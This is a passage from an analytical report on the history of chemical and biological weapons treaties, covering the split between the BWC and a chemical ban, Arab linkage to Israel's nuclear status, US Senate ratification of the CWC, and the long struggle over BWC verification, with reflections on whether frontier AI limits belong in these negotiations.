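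The Soviet leaders' private reasons are less clear. In a White House memorandum written that day, *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, Michael Guhin supposed that they expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol soon. In 1971, an official at the United Nations Office at Geneva told the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson that he did not believe the Soviet shift and the expected ratification were connected. The timing supports the official's view, because the Soviet draft arrived just after reports that a Senate committee might hold up the Protocol. Wright suggests that Nixon's renunciation may have persuaded Moscow that he was ready to negotiate. But Soviet leaders did not intend to follow his example, and at the end of 1971 they approved a massive expansion of their own biological weapons programme, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University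 of Maryland.

The Soviet reversal left supporters of a joint treaty without their most powerful ally. Mexico's delegate could not understand how a division that Moscow had called unacceptable had suddenly become beneficial. But the critics chose to amend the biological treaty rather than boycott it. On 5 August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, and 11 non-aligned members proposed changes to tie the treaty more firmly to a chemical ban. The superpowers accepted some of them. Twelve states, all from the two superpowers' blocs, sponsored the final text on 28 September. The non-aligned members declined to endorse it because they had not won everything they asked for.

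In December the General Assembly commended the treaty by 110 votes to none. France abstained, and its delegate warned of "disarmament without control", as CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology* records. China, which did not sign, later called the treaty a sham because it left out chemical weapons.

### What the negotiators gave up

Accounts differ on whether the superpowers removed inspection from the treaty. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, testified to the U.S. House of Representatives that they deleted on-site verification from the British draft (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). But Kissinger told Nixon in 1971 that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for it (*Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*), and the British texts support Kissinger's account.

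The final treaty has a weaker procedure for investigating complaints than Britain proposed. Under Britain's draft, a state that believed it had suffered a biological attack could ask the UN Secretary-General to establish the facts before the Security Council discussed them. Under the final treaty, complaints go to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The superpowers also dropped Britain's ban on research and its explicit ban on use. Kissinger thought a ban on use was unnecessary if states could not possess the weapons. The British ambassador, Henry Hainworth, objected that omitting it would leave states' reservations to the Geneva Protocol in force.

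According to Kissinger, all the American agencies involved agreed to do without inspectors. Effective inspections would have been extraordinarily intrusive for both the United States and the Soviet Union, and the agencies also doubted that biological weapons were very useful.

### The promise in Article IX

The treaty's supporters offered a promise to negotiate a chemical weapons ban instead of the ban itself. Britain's first draft had referred only to strengthening constraints on the *use* of chemical weapons, but pressure from the non-aligned states led to a much broader commitment in the final Article IX. Each party recognises the objective of an effective prohibition and undertakes to negotiate "in good faith" towards "early agreement" on ending development and production and destroying stocks. This commitment worried American military leaders. In September 1971 the Joint Chiefs of Staff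 sent the defense secretary a memorandum mostly about the obligations the treaty might create on chemical weapons.

But Article IX has no deadline. Pakistan had asked for a chemical treaty within three years, and Mexico for a moratorium on making the deadliest chemical agents in the meantime. Neither demand succeeded, and the critics had to settle for a review of progress after five years. A disappointed government could not properly suspend its own obligations either. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) points out that each party to the BWC commits itself separately and in all circumstances, whereas many states had agreed to observe the Geneva Protocol only towards states that also observed it.

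After negotiators in Geneva separated the two subjects, chemical weapons issues delayed the biological treaty again, this time for more than two years in the US Senate. Nixon sent the BWC to the Senate in August 1972, but the Foreign Relations Committee held it back until the government resolved a dispute over whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides. The Senate approved both agreements on the same day in December 1974, and the BWC took effect in March 1975.

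The United States and the Soviet Union announced in 1974 that they would negotiate on chemical weapons, and began direct talks in August 1976. Wright reports that by August 1979 they had broadly agreed on what to ban and on the use of on-site inspection. Relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature only in January 1993, almost 21 years after the Biological Weapons Convention, and took effect in 1997.

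The United States made no chemical weapons between 1969 and December 1987, so the arms race that Soviet diplomats had predicted did not immediately follow on the American side. But the delay in banning chemical weapons mattered elsewhere. In the 1980s Iraq attacked Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians with mustard gas and nerve agents. Iraq was already violating the Geneva Protocol, so another prohibition might not have restrained it. Controls on chemical exports and production, however, could have made the weapons harder to obtain.

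### Was the early ban worth the price?

Separating biological from chemical weapons almost certainly produced a biological ban sooner. In 1970 American negotiators said that insisting on a single agreement would mean no concrete progress for a considerable time, and a year later Soviet negotiators also saw no prospect of a quick joint treaty. Both governments wanted to keep chemical weapons, so their predictions partly reflected their own intentions. But a joint treaty would have achieved little without the two countries. In terms of bargaining theory, chemical weapons were an extra issue that would have blocked an otherwise achievable biological ban.

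The value of the early ban is harder to judge. Sweden called a treaty limited to biological weapons a very marginal measure. Mexico argued that states could renounce biological weapons unilaterally, as Nixon had, while they negotiated a treaty on both kinds of weapon, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971). The United States had already stopped its programme, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own. But few governments had made unilateral promises, and a later government can easily withdraw one. The BWC had more than 40 parties on the day it took effect, according to a British minister's speech quoted by UNODA.

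The critics who believed that the split gave away their leverage over chemical weapons probably had little leverage to lose. The State Department and Kissinger valued the biological treaty chiefly because it would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted. The United States could therefore wait for a biological treaty, and it was unlikely to accept an unverified chemical ban in exchange for one.

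The critics have a stronger case on verification. The United States demanded inspections for chemical weapons but waived them for biological ones, so it would have accepted a joint treaty only with inspections. If the two kinds of weapons had stayed together, the inspections that governments agreed to for chemical weapons in the 1990s might have covered biological weapons too. They might also have come later or not at all, because laboratories are harder to check than chemical plants and governments have since failed to agree on inspections for the BWC. SIPRI doubted in 1971 that verification had ever been the real obstacle, noting that governments had "easily solved or just put aside" the same problems once they decided to do without biological weapons.

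In a joint negotiation, stronger biological controls would probably have to wait for an agreement on AI limits, much as disagreement over chemical weapons was delaying a biological weapons ban in 1970. The leading states value frontier AI highly, most of it belongs to commercial industry, and governments have not agreed how to verify a limit. But separating the subjects would not bring biological inspections as quickly as it brought the BWC. In 1971 the superpowers were agreeing to ban weapons that they publicly considered nearly useless, and they left out the inspections that some governments now want.

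Morocco's staged treaty would have covered both kinds of weapons without delaying the biological ban. It attracted interest from both blocs before the Soviet reversal made it unnecessary. But Morocco later dropped the time limit for the chemical part, so a government that disliked the chemical ban could have stalled it indefinitely by refusing to agree on verification. A treaty that banned AI-assisted weapons work immediately and left limits on AI models to a later protocol would have the same weakness unless it set a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

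## What happened when states tied the chemical weapons ban to other demands?

Governments and legislators have often asked for something in return for accepting the CWC. Developing countries wanted freer trade in chemicals. The Arab League demanded that Israel first join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel has conceded nothing in more than thirty years, and the League's members dropped the demand one after another until only Egypt was left. An American senator wanted to reorganise the State Department. He won a promise of the reorganisation in April 1997, and the United States joined the CWC the same month.

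### Israel's nuclear weapons and the Arab boycott

Egypt saw the coming chemical weapons ban as a way to press Israel to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty's members, apart from five recognised nuclear powers, promise not to possess nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. Israel has never joined, and most experts believe it has nuclear weapons, although its governments neither confirm nor deny it. At a conference in Paris in January 1989, Egypt threatened a united Arab boycott of the chemical weapons ban unless Israel joined the NPT, according to IEMed, a research institute in Barcelona.

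The Arab League adopted Resolution 5232 in September 1992, soon after negotiators finished the text of the CWC. The resolution made carrying out the convention depend on Israel's response to calls to join the NPT and on progress towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, according to The Trench's *Regional security and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

In effect, the League proposed that Arab states give up chemical weapons in exchange for Israel giving up nuclear ones. But most Arab states had no chemical weapons to give up, and Israel saw its nuclear weapons as a last defence of its existence. IEMed also notes that the Arab governments that had used chemical weapons had used them against other Arabs or Muslims, never against Israel.

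Support for the boycott was weak from the start. On the day the signing began, Bellamy (1993) reported in *Arabs hold back on chemical arms ban* that many Arab governments privately supported the convention. The Arab League's secretary-general had announced the night before that some of them would sign. Later on the opening day, the Israeli foreign minister, Shimon Peres, proposed a regional zone free of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, with mutual verification. The news agency JTA credited Israel's willingness to discuss nuclear weapons with opening the way for Arab signatures, but the League made its announcement before Peres spoke. JTA's sources also expected Libya to sign, but it didn't join until 2004.

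Nine Arab states were full members by the end of 1997, including Algeria, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan. The League's resolution expressed a shared position but did not stop any member from joining. The CWC restricts its members' trade in certain chemicals with states outside it, which worried Gulf and North African governments with oil and chemical industries. It also promises help to members that face a chemical attack. Jordan, which borders Israel, Syria and Iraq, joined after the head of the OPCW gave it explicit assurances. *Preventing Chemical Warfare and Terrorism* (Mills, 2002) reports that 13 League members had joined and two more had signed.

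### The states that stayed out

The convention had 193 parties in August 2025, according to OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025). Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined, and the Arms Control Association lists the same four. Members have urged them to join "without preconditions".

Only Egypt still applies the League's policy. According to Bino (2017), in *The Pursuit of a WMD-Free Zone in the Middle East*, Egypt says it is also withholding ratification of the BWC as leverage over Israel. Egyptian officials reject the suggestion that Egypt should join the CWC to build confidence, because it already belongs to the NPT. Their objection is reasonable, since Egypt joined the NPT in 1981 and Israel did not follow. Staying out of the CWC also does Egypt little harm. Mills expected trade restrictions to do limited damage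 because Egypt uses much of its chemical production at home.

Israel signed the CWC on the first day and took part in the preparatory meetings. In May 1997 its ambassador said it would seek to ratify "subject to regional concerns". Four months later a senior Israeli official announced that Israel would not ratify, because the chemical threat from its neighbours was growing. The Trench, a blog by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, argues that Arab ambiguity about chemical weapons probably increased Israel's reluctance. If so, the League's condition made Israel less willing to disarm. Other factors included clashes with Palestinians and uncertainty about whether the convention would let soldiers use tear gas.

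The Trench also blames the League's resolution for giving Iraq, Libya and Syria a "safe haven" in which to continue their chemical programmes. This probably overstates the resolution's influence, because UN inspectors were already dismantling Iraq's arsenal, and a change in League policy would hardly have persuaded Libya and Syria to give up theirs. But the resolution did give Libya and Syria a respectable reason to refuse.

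Syria had said it would not join the CWC until Israel joined the NPT. In September 2013 it dropped that condition and got nothing from Israel in return. The United States had threatened air strikes after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria submitted its accession the same day. It declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

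Joining under threat did not make Syria comply. OPCW investigators later established that it had used chemical weapons several times since 2014, according to SIPRI. In 2025, the new government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's regime promised full cooperation. OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

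### A zone free of three kinds of weapons

In 1974, Iran proposed a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons at the United Nations, with Egypt as co-sponsor. In 1990, the Egyptian president, Hosni Mubarak, widened the proposal to cover all weapons of mass destruction, with equal obligations for every state in the region. This answered the complaint that Arab states wanted Israel to disarm while some of them kept chemical weapons. It also meant that agreement on one kind of weapon would have to wait for agreement on the others.

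Supporters of the zone then tied it to the future of the NPT. In 1995, when the treaty's members had to decide how long to extend it, Arab states accepted an indefinite extension partly because the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution in favour of the zone. Like the BWC's promise of a chemical weapons ban, the resolution had no deadline. NPT members didn't call a conference on the zone until 2010, and they planned it for 2012. The United States postponed it indefinitely, and Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in protest. The NPT's 2015 review conference then ended without an agreed document. Bino notes that people still argue over how much the dispute about the zone contributed to that outcome, but it had clearly made a separate negotiation harder.

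The United Nations' *Report of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East Zone* (2025) explains that the General Assembly has since arranged a week-long annual conference on the zone. UNIDIR's *Sixth Session of the Conference* reports that 22 of the 24 states invited as members took part in the November 2025 session. Israel and Comoros stayed away, as did the United States, which was invited as an observer. Diplomats scheduled another session for November 2026. That month Kuwait again called for the zone, which still does not exist, and for oversight of all Israel's nuclear sites, Al-Anba's *الكويت ضرورة إنشاء منطقة خالية من الأسلحة النووية والدمار الشامل* (2026) reports.

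Specialists disagree about whether a Middle East zone free of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons needs fewer links between the three or more. In *Biological and Chemical Weapons and the Prospective Disarmament Process in the Middle East*, Zanders (2012) knew of no negotiated zone that covered all three, apart from uninhabited places such as Antarctica and the seabed. He argues that rivals can most easily give up weapons that play similar roles in their military plans, as American and Soviet missiles did. In the Middle East, states held different weapons for different purposes, and some held none. Even if Israel had been willing to trade its nuclear weapons for Syria's chemical ones, it would still have wanted nuclear weapons against Iran. Zanders therefore advises negotiators not to make chemical disarmament wait for nuclear disarmament.

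Bino would instead reconnect the zone to the wider Arab–Israeli peace process. Egypt wants to remove Israel's nuclear advantage, while Israel wants normal relations with its neighbours, so a broader negotiation could offer each side something it values. Bargaining theory supports this in principle. But governments tried something similar between 1992 and 1995, when a working group on arms control met as part of the peace process. The group agreed on some confidence-building measures and then stalled, largely because Egypt and Israel disagreed about chemical and nuclear weapons. Arab negotiators also distrust Israel's habit of dividing the problem into small steps, such as a zone free only of chemical weapons, because they fear the nuclear step will never come.

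### Trade as a reward for joining

The CWC's own trade rules influenced Arab governments more than the League's resolution did. Members may not sell non-members the most dangerous chemicals on the treaty's schedules, and since April 2000 the ban has also covered a second group with more civilian uses. Making trade conditional on membership works best on states that have much to buy or sell and little military reason to stay out, as the Gulf states did.

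Israel was a harder case. Mills reports an estimate that it would lose $100 million to $200 million if members also banned sales of a third group of chemicals, which includes ingredients for fertilisers and construction materials. Israel's trade ministry supported ratification, but its defence ministry resisted even reviewing the question. Members never imposed the third ban, and they still sell these chemicals to non-members if the buyer's government certifies that they are for permitted purposes.

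Developing countries also wanted a promise about trade among the treaty's members. In 1985, after Iraq used imported materials to make poison gas, a group of mainly Western governments had formed the Australia Group to coordinate controls on exports that could help a country make chemical weapons. Countries such as Iran, India and Pakistan saw little reason to open their factories to inspectors if rich countries kept refusing to sell them chemicals and equipment.

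The negotiators responded with Article XI, which bars members from maintaining restrictions among themselves that would impede peaceful trade in chemicals and are incompatible with the convention. It also requires them to review their trade rules to make them consistent with the convention's purpose. Article X of the BWC contains a similar promise. In August 1992 Australia stated on behalf of the Australia Group that the participating governments would review their controls with the aim of removing them for CWC members that fully complied.

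Each side could read the vague wording as a success. Developing countries expected the Australia Group to wind down, while its participants could say that careful export controls served the convention's purpose. The participants kept the Group, which now has more than 40 members. Iran and others have complained ever since that it discriminates against them, but India, once a critic, joined in 2018. The wording helped governments finish the treaty in 1992, but they still haven't settled the dispute it left.

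### How Clinton got the treaty through the Senate

Article XI nearly kept the United States out of the convention. Conservatives in the US Senate feared that it would oblige Americans to sell chemical technology to hostile states. The treaty needed 67 of the 100 votes, and the White House had withdrawn it on the day of a scheduled vote in September 1996. Unless the United States ratified before the convention took effect on 29 April 1997, it would not be a member at the start. In a letter quoted in the Congressional Record, the heads of 53 chemical companies warned of hundreds of millions of dollars in lost sales if the country stayed out.

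Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, was holding the treaty in committee. He called it neither global nor verifiable, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. President Bill Clinton's administration made concessions to get it released, according to Leklem's *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party*. Among other things, it agreed to merge the independent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department, which Helms had long wanted. Senate leaders then scheduled a vote for 24 April on a resolution Helms had written, with 33 conditions. The administration accepted 28, and the Senate could remove each of the other five by a simple majority.

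Supporters of the treaty called these five the "killer" conditions, and the Senate removed them all. One would have kept the United States out until China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had ratified. Syria joined in 2013 and North Korea never has, so this condition would still be keeping the United States out. Another would have made it wait for Russia to ratify. A third would have required confidence that American intelligence could detect a violation involving a single ton of chemical agent, which the administration said it could not certify. The other two would have excluded inspectors from certain countries and required changes to the treaty, including Article XI.

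The Senate's Republican leader, Trent Lott, would not support the treaty without a further assurance. Clinton wrote to him that he would be prepared to withdraw the United States from the treaty if other members abused either Article XI or the article on assistance against chemical attack in a way that endangered supreme American interests. Lott called the commitment "unprecedented", though the convention already gave every member a right to withdraw on similar grounds. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Clinton's concessions had secured a vote on the treaty, but Helms still voted against it.

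The United States ratified on 25 April, and 12 more states, including China and South Korea, followed before the convention took effect four days later. Some may have been waiting for the United States, which would make the first killer condition look especially counterproductive.

The agreement with the Senate had lasting drawbacks. The arms control agency lost its independence in 1999. One of the 28 accepted conditions protected the Australia Group's controls, which made it harder for the United States to give developing countries what they thought Article XI promised. Another weakened verification by barring inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. A third preserved an existing order on the military use of tear gas, the subject that had delayed the BWC in the Senate two decades earlier. In his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons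 Convention* (1997), President Clinton promised to carry out the conditions but reserved his constitutional powers.

Helms asked for something that Clinton controlled, could promise immediately and valued less than the treaty. The Arab League asked Israel for something Israel valued far more than Arab membership of the CWC, and Arab states went without the treaty's benefits while they waited. A government that blocked biological inspections until the United States and China limited frontier AI would be in much the same position as Egypt, unless those two countries badly wanted the inspections. It could more realistically ask for technology, funding or help with disease control in return for its consent. Even that would be harder to arrange than Clinton's deal with Helms, because Clinton had to satisfy only a few senators rather than 189 governments.

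## Why does the biological weapons ban still lack verification?

Negotiators left inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1971, and its members have made only one serious attempt to add them. That attempt ended in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol and the consensus rule stopped other governments from continuing without American support. The talks due to end in December 2026 have the smaller aim of creating a group to discuss verification for several years. Creating that group depends on settling disputes about trade, sanctions and money, and so would any limit on frontier AI that governments added to the talks.

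### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was already violating the BWC when it took effect in 1975. In the early 1970s it had created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose institutes both did medical research and developed weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected otherwise, but the BWC gave it no right to inspect the plant, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the Security Council. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military was responsible. Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, led a team to the city that year.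 They showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

Defectors exposed much more of the Soviet programme than any treaty procedure did. After the director of a Biopreparat institute fled to Britain in 1989, American and British experts visited four of the organisation's sites. They saw equipment suited to weapons work, which their hosts said was for civilian use. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on further visits to one another's laboratories, but Russia kept its military laboratories closed and the visits soon stopped.

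Supporters of verification can argue that inspectors with a right of entry might have settled the Sverdlovsk question in weeks instead of 13 years. Sceptics can reply that the experts who toured the four institutes already suspected a weapons programme but could not prove it.

### Twenty-one ways to check

In 1991 BWC members asked government experts to study verification as a scientific and technical problem. The group, known as VEREX, worked through 1992 and 1993 and identified 21 possible measures. These included on-site measures, such as interviews, audits and sampling, and measures that need no visit, such as declarations and satellite images. The experts concluded that some of the measures would make the convention more effective, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

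The main difficulty was that biological agents reproduce. Inspectors can check a nuclear or chemical plant partly by comparing how much material goes in with how much comes out. That comparison is of little use for bacteria, because a laboratory can destroy its stock before a visit and grow a new one from a single vial.

Other materials can still provide evidence of a weapons programme. In the mid-1990s, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But the inspectors had needed four years, even with the sweeping powers that the Security Council gave them after the 1991 Gulf War.

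CBW Events notes that nobody has thoroughly examined the technical side of BWC verification since VEREX reported in 1993. Governments arguing about inspections are therefore relying on a study that predates most of modern biotechnology.

### How the protocol failed

BWC members began negotiating a binding protocol in January 1995, in a body called the Ad Hoc Group. By spring 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had assembled a compromise text. Under it, each state would declare certain sites every year, including biodefence facilities, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would send staff to randomly chosen declared sites and could investigate suspected violations. The host could restrict what visitors saw in order to protect commercial and military secrets.

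On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that no redrafting would make it acceptable. He argued that the protocol would do little to expose a determined violator, because weapons work can happen in many ordinary laboratories. Yet visits might reveal the secrets of American drug companies and of the government's biodefence research. Washington also feared that the protocol would undermine export controls such as those of the Australia Group.

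Supporters of the protocol, including most of the United States' European allies, replied that nobody had expected it to catch every violator. They argued that declarations and visits would make a secret programme harder to hide and give governments a lawful way to pursue their suspicions. The OPCW's inspectors had been visiting chemical plants since 1997 under similar rules for protecting secrets. Some supporters also complained that American negotiators had pressed for weaker visits and then criticised the text as weak.

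The United States objected that visits would be too weak to find weapons and intrusive enough to reveal secrets. These objections could both be true, although they seem contradictory. A visitor to a declared vaccine factory might learn about a valuable manufacturing process while an undeclared weapons laboratory went unvisited. The supporters' better argument was that without a protocol, a violator would not have to declare anything or accept any visits.

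Because the negotiation required consensus, the United States' refusal ended it. Several delegations wanted to continue without the United States and could have done so under a different rule, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). Even then, they might not have finished. Frederico Meyer, who now chairs the Working Group and was a Brazilian diplomat in Geneva at the time, recalls that governments still disagreed widely on fundamental parts of the text. Export controls were among the most contentious issues.

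Members have since had to rely on confidence-building measures, a system begun in 1986 under which they report annually on laboratories and other relevant activities. In 2024, 113 of the 187 members submitted a report. Nobody checks the reports, and members broadly agree that they contain too little detail to show whether a state is complying.

### Technology in return for verification

The 2022 review conference put verification back on the agenda when it created the Working Group. The group's seven topics are international cooperation, scientific developments, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for countries that suffer an attack, and the convention's organisation and finances. Governments disagree widely about which of these matter most, and much of the bargaining is over Article X, which covers international cooperation on peaceful uses of biology.

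Article X requires members to carry out the convention without hampering one another's economic and technological development, and gives each a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Countries that import biotechnology want to be able to challenge a refused export licence, and some regard economic sanctions as a breach of the article. Exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale might help someone make a weapon. The two sides have repeated these positions for decades.

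CBW Events reports that members could agree on a Working Group in 2022 largely because the conference also promised a mechanism for carrying out Article X. Negotiators now envisage a steering group of up to 20 states that would manage aid projects. All members would advise, and a trust fund would pay for the projects. The conference also promised a mechanism to review science and technology, in which a committee of up to 25 independent experts would report to a larger body open to every member. Although the two mechanisms are separate, governments have tied them together politically, so neither is likely to pass without the other. Delegates have reordered paragraphs so that the two texts mirror each other.

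The draft provides only for more discussion of verification. The 2027 review conference would set up another working group, open to all members, to examine possible measures but not to carry out inspections. The group would meet for about 20 days a year. The UN staff who serve the convention estimate the cost at roughly $600,000 a year, about 30% of the BWC's annual budget.

Almost all members accept the idea of the new group but disagree about its scope. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States proposed in February 2026 that the group focus on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted verification to cover "all provisions of the Convention", which include Article X. On that reading, verification would check whether richer countries are sharing technology,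 as well as whether countries are making weapons.

Two governments have used the consensus rule most often. Iran insists that all parts of the Working Group's mandate receive equal treatment, and it considerably weakened the results of the last two review conferences. Russia has relied more on procedure. In December 2024, many members wanted a special conference to adopt the two mechanisms early, but Russia stopped the plan by announcing its own interpretation of the mandate. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, then signed a paper giving a different interpretation.

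### The August 2026 session

The Working Group met again from 17 to 21 August 2026. Its draft report shows text in green if delegations have accepted it in a formal meeting, and in yellow if they have accepted it only in informal talks. Meyer began by asking the full meeting to turn the yellow text green, which had gone fairly smoothly at earlier sessions. A delegation objected to the first paragraph, and objections to others followed. Most of the yellow text passed that day, but Meyer kept asking delegations why they were now refusing wording they had accepted in informal talks. CBW Events reports that he ended the day early, telling everyone to go home and "think about if they want to be serious".

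The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. The 2022 review conference had referred to "possible legally-binding measures" to leave the matter open. Some governments reply that no verification system works without legal force, and in November 2025 China called for a binding protocol. India asked that any arrangement apply equally to all members.

States also disagreed over the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. This voluntary code of conduct, named after the Chinese city, sets out principles for responsible work in the life sciences. In 2022 the United States had wanted the review conference to endorse the guidelines, but it now proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them. Russia opposed the deletion. Iran suggested that the group "take note" of the guidelines. China replied that an earlier draft had said "endorse" and that it would accept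 nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

Meyer left the hardest subjects for later: sanctions, the role of consensus in the new bodies, and whether the annual meeting of members could take decisions. India and Norway led private talks on sanctions, where one of them saw "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". By Friday, delegations had rewritten a paragraph about restrictions on transfers to recall what earlier review conferences had said. They agreed on the new version, though one of its two sub-paragraphs remained open.

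The trust fund divided governments that usually work together. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute unless the European Union, which is not a member of the convention, could donate too. The United States objected to donations from non-members, while every other delegation that spoke favoured allowing them. India pointed out that supporters had already given up the original plan to charge all members and accepted voluntary contributions instead.

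The small groups made progress. On verification, the Dutch facilitator borrowed wording from the convention's prohibitions, and delegations accepted almost all the remaining sub-paragraphs on what the new group should discuss. They also settled the section on confidence-building measures, although Iran and the United States had both asked for more time at lunchtime on the last day.

By the end of the week, delegations had provisionally accepted 93.5% of the text, counting both green and yellow passages, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The share had been about half in December 2025 and about three-quarters in February. The 93.5% figure overstates how close the group was to finishing, because delegations accepted the easy paragraphs first and no paragraph counts unless the whole report passes.

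On his last working day in Geneva, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned the group that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He was optimistic about December, but he said failure would put governments back where they were in 2021, before they had put verification on the agenda, and he did not expect them to repeat the effort.

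### The last session and the 2027 conference

The report was still unfinished when the last session opened on 7 December 2026. UN secretary-general António Guterres urged delegations to reach consensus that week so that the review conference could act "without delay", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The annual meeting of members, due from 14 to 16 December, is to set the conference's dates. Since 2022, the annual meetings have done little more than schedule further meetings, because Russia objects to the rules on how observers take part.

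If delegations agree on the report, the review conference can adopt it and set up the two mechanisms and the verification group. Meyer wants parts of the package to take effect at the conference, since anything that needs a further decision might be delayed until the next conference in 2032. Members would also have to pay for the package, and Richard Guthrie, who writes the reports for CBW Events, estimates that this first phase would cost two to three times the convention's present budget.

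Guthrie finds it hard to see what the 2027 conference could achieve if they fail, because many governments would not want to spend another four years on a process that might produce nothing. Some delegates have begun to ask privately whether part of the work could move elsewhere.

One candidate is the Geneva Protocol of 1925. It bans the use of biological weapons, so its parties could plausibly work on investigating alleged attacks and on the scientific advice investigators need. It has no equivalent of Article X, so they would not have to balance every step on science against a step on aid and trade, the issue that is holding up the rest.

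The Protocol's narrow scope is also a weakness. Developing countries accepted the Working Group partly because it promised them something under Article X, and they would have little reason to follow the work to a forum that offered them nothing. Because the Protocol covers only use, its parties would also have no basis for inspecting a laboratory before an attack. The UN secretary-general can already order investigations of alleged use. Moving the work to the Protocol might improve those investigations, but it would leave the BWC's main gap open. The Protocol would suit AI limits even less, because training a model is far removed from using a weapon.

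### Whether AI makes agreement more urgent

Officials cite AI as a reason to hurry. Guterres told delegations in December that technology was "outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it". Interest in Washington has also grown. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in 2025 that the United States would develop an AI system to verify the ban.

The negotiating record gives little sign that concern about AI changes positions. Meyer opened the August session by warning about AI-designed viruses, and that same day delegations reopened text they had already accepted. The disputes that remained at the end of the week were about sanctions, donors and decision rules, and a government can be alarmed by AI without changing its mind on any of those. Alarm may even worsen the Article X dispute if it leads exporting countries to guard their technology more closely.

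In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The attacks made the US government far more worried about biological weapons, but it still objected to the draft verification protocol. At the review conference that December, it proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. When it resumed, members agreed only to hold annual meetings.

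The approaching deadline is probably the bigger reason for the quick progress between December 2025 and August 2026. Guthrie notes that diplomats make their final compromises only when time is very short, although they have also failed by leaving too much for the last few days.

AI strengthens the case for the scientific mechanism. A review every five years is of little use for models that change within months, whereas an expert committee could report on them every year. But many delegates want the text to be "technology-agnostic" so that it does not go out of date, and they have been reluctant to name particular technologies in it. Iran went further in December 2025, arguing that any new biological technique with a significant chemical side belongs under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). If CWC members in turn argued that such techniques belong under the BWC because of their biological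 side, neither treaty would cover them. A government could make a similar argument, with more justification, to keep general-purpose AI off the BWC's agenda.

### Whether AI limits would overload the talks

The Working Group has had 60 negotiating days over four years for its seven topics and two mechanisms, and it needed the last five to finish. Some delegations usually have only one person available, and when five small groups met at once in August, those delegations could not follow them all. Few of these delegations could also send specialists in chips and model training.

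AI controls would also be much more contentious than the present topics. Governments spent part of the final ten days of negotiations deciding whether to "acknowledge" or "take note of" a voluntary code. A binding limit on frontier AI would restrict a technology that both China and the United States consider vital, and either could veto it.

Yet the 2022 agreement is evidence that adding an issue can help. Verification returned to the agenda because the package included cooperation under Article X, which reluctant states wanted. An AI limit would deter most of them. A developing country that already resents being refused export licences could easily see controls on chips and models as one more way of denying it technology. Sharing AI tools for vaccine design or disease surveillance would fit Article X much better, but it would be an incentive to accept limits, and governments would still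 have to negotiate the limits themselves.

The BWC's timetable is another obstacle. If the 2027 conference creates the verification group, it will have about 80 working days before it reports in 2032. Members might begin to negotiate only after that. The Ad Hoc Group worked for six and a half years without finishing. If new negotiations took as long, a protocol that included AI limits would not be ready before the end of 2038, and governments would still have to ratify it.

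## What happened when autonomous weapons were taken to an existing arms convention?

Governments have tried once to write rules for an AI technology under an existing weapons treaty. In November 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Thirteen years later, on 21 November 2026, they agreed to draft an instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Using the CCW brought the leading military powers into the talks but gave each of them a veto.

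### A treaty designed for additions

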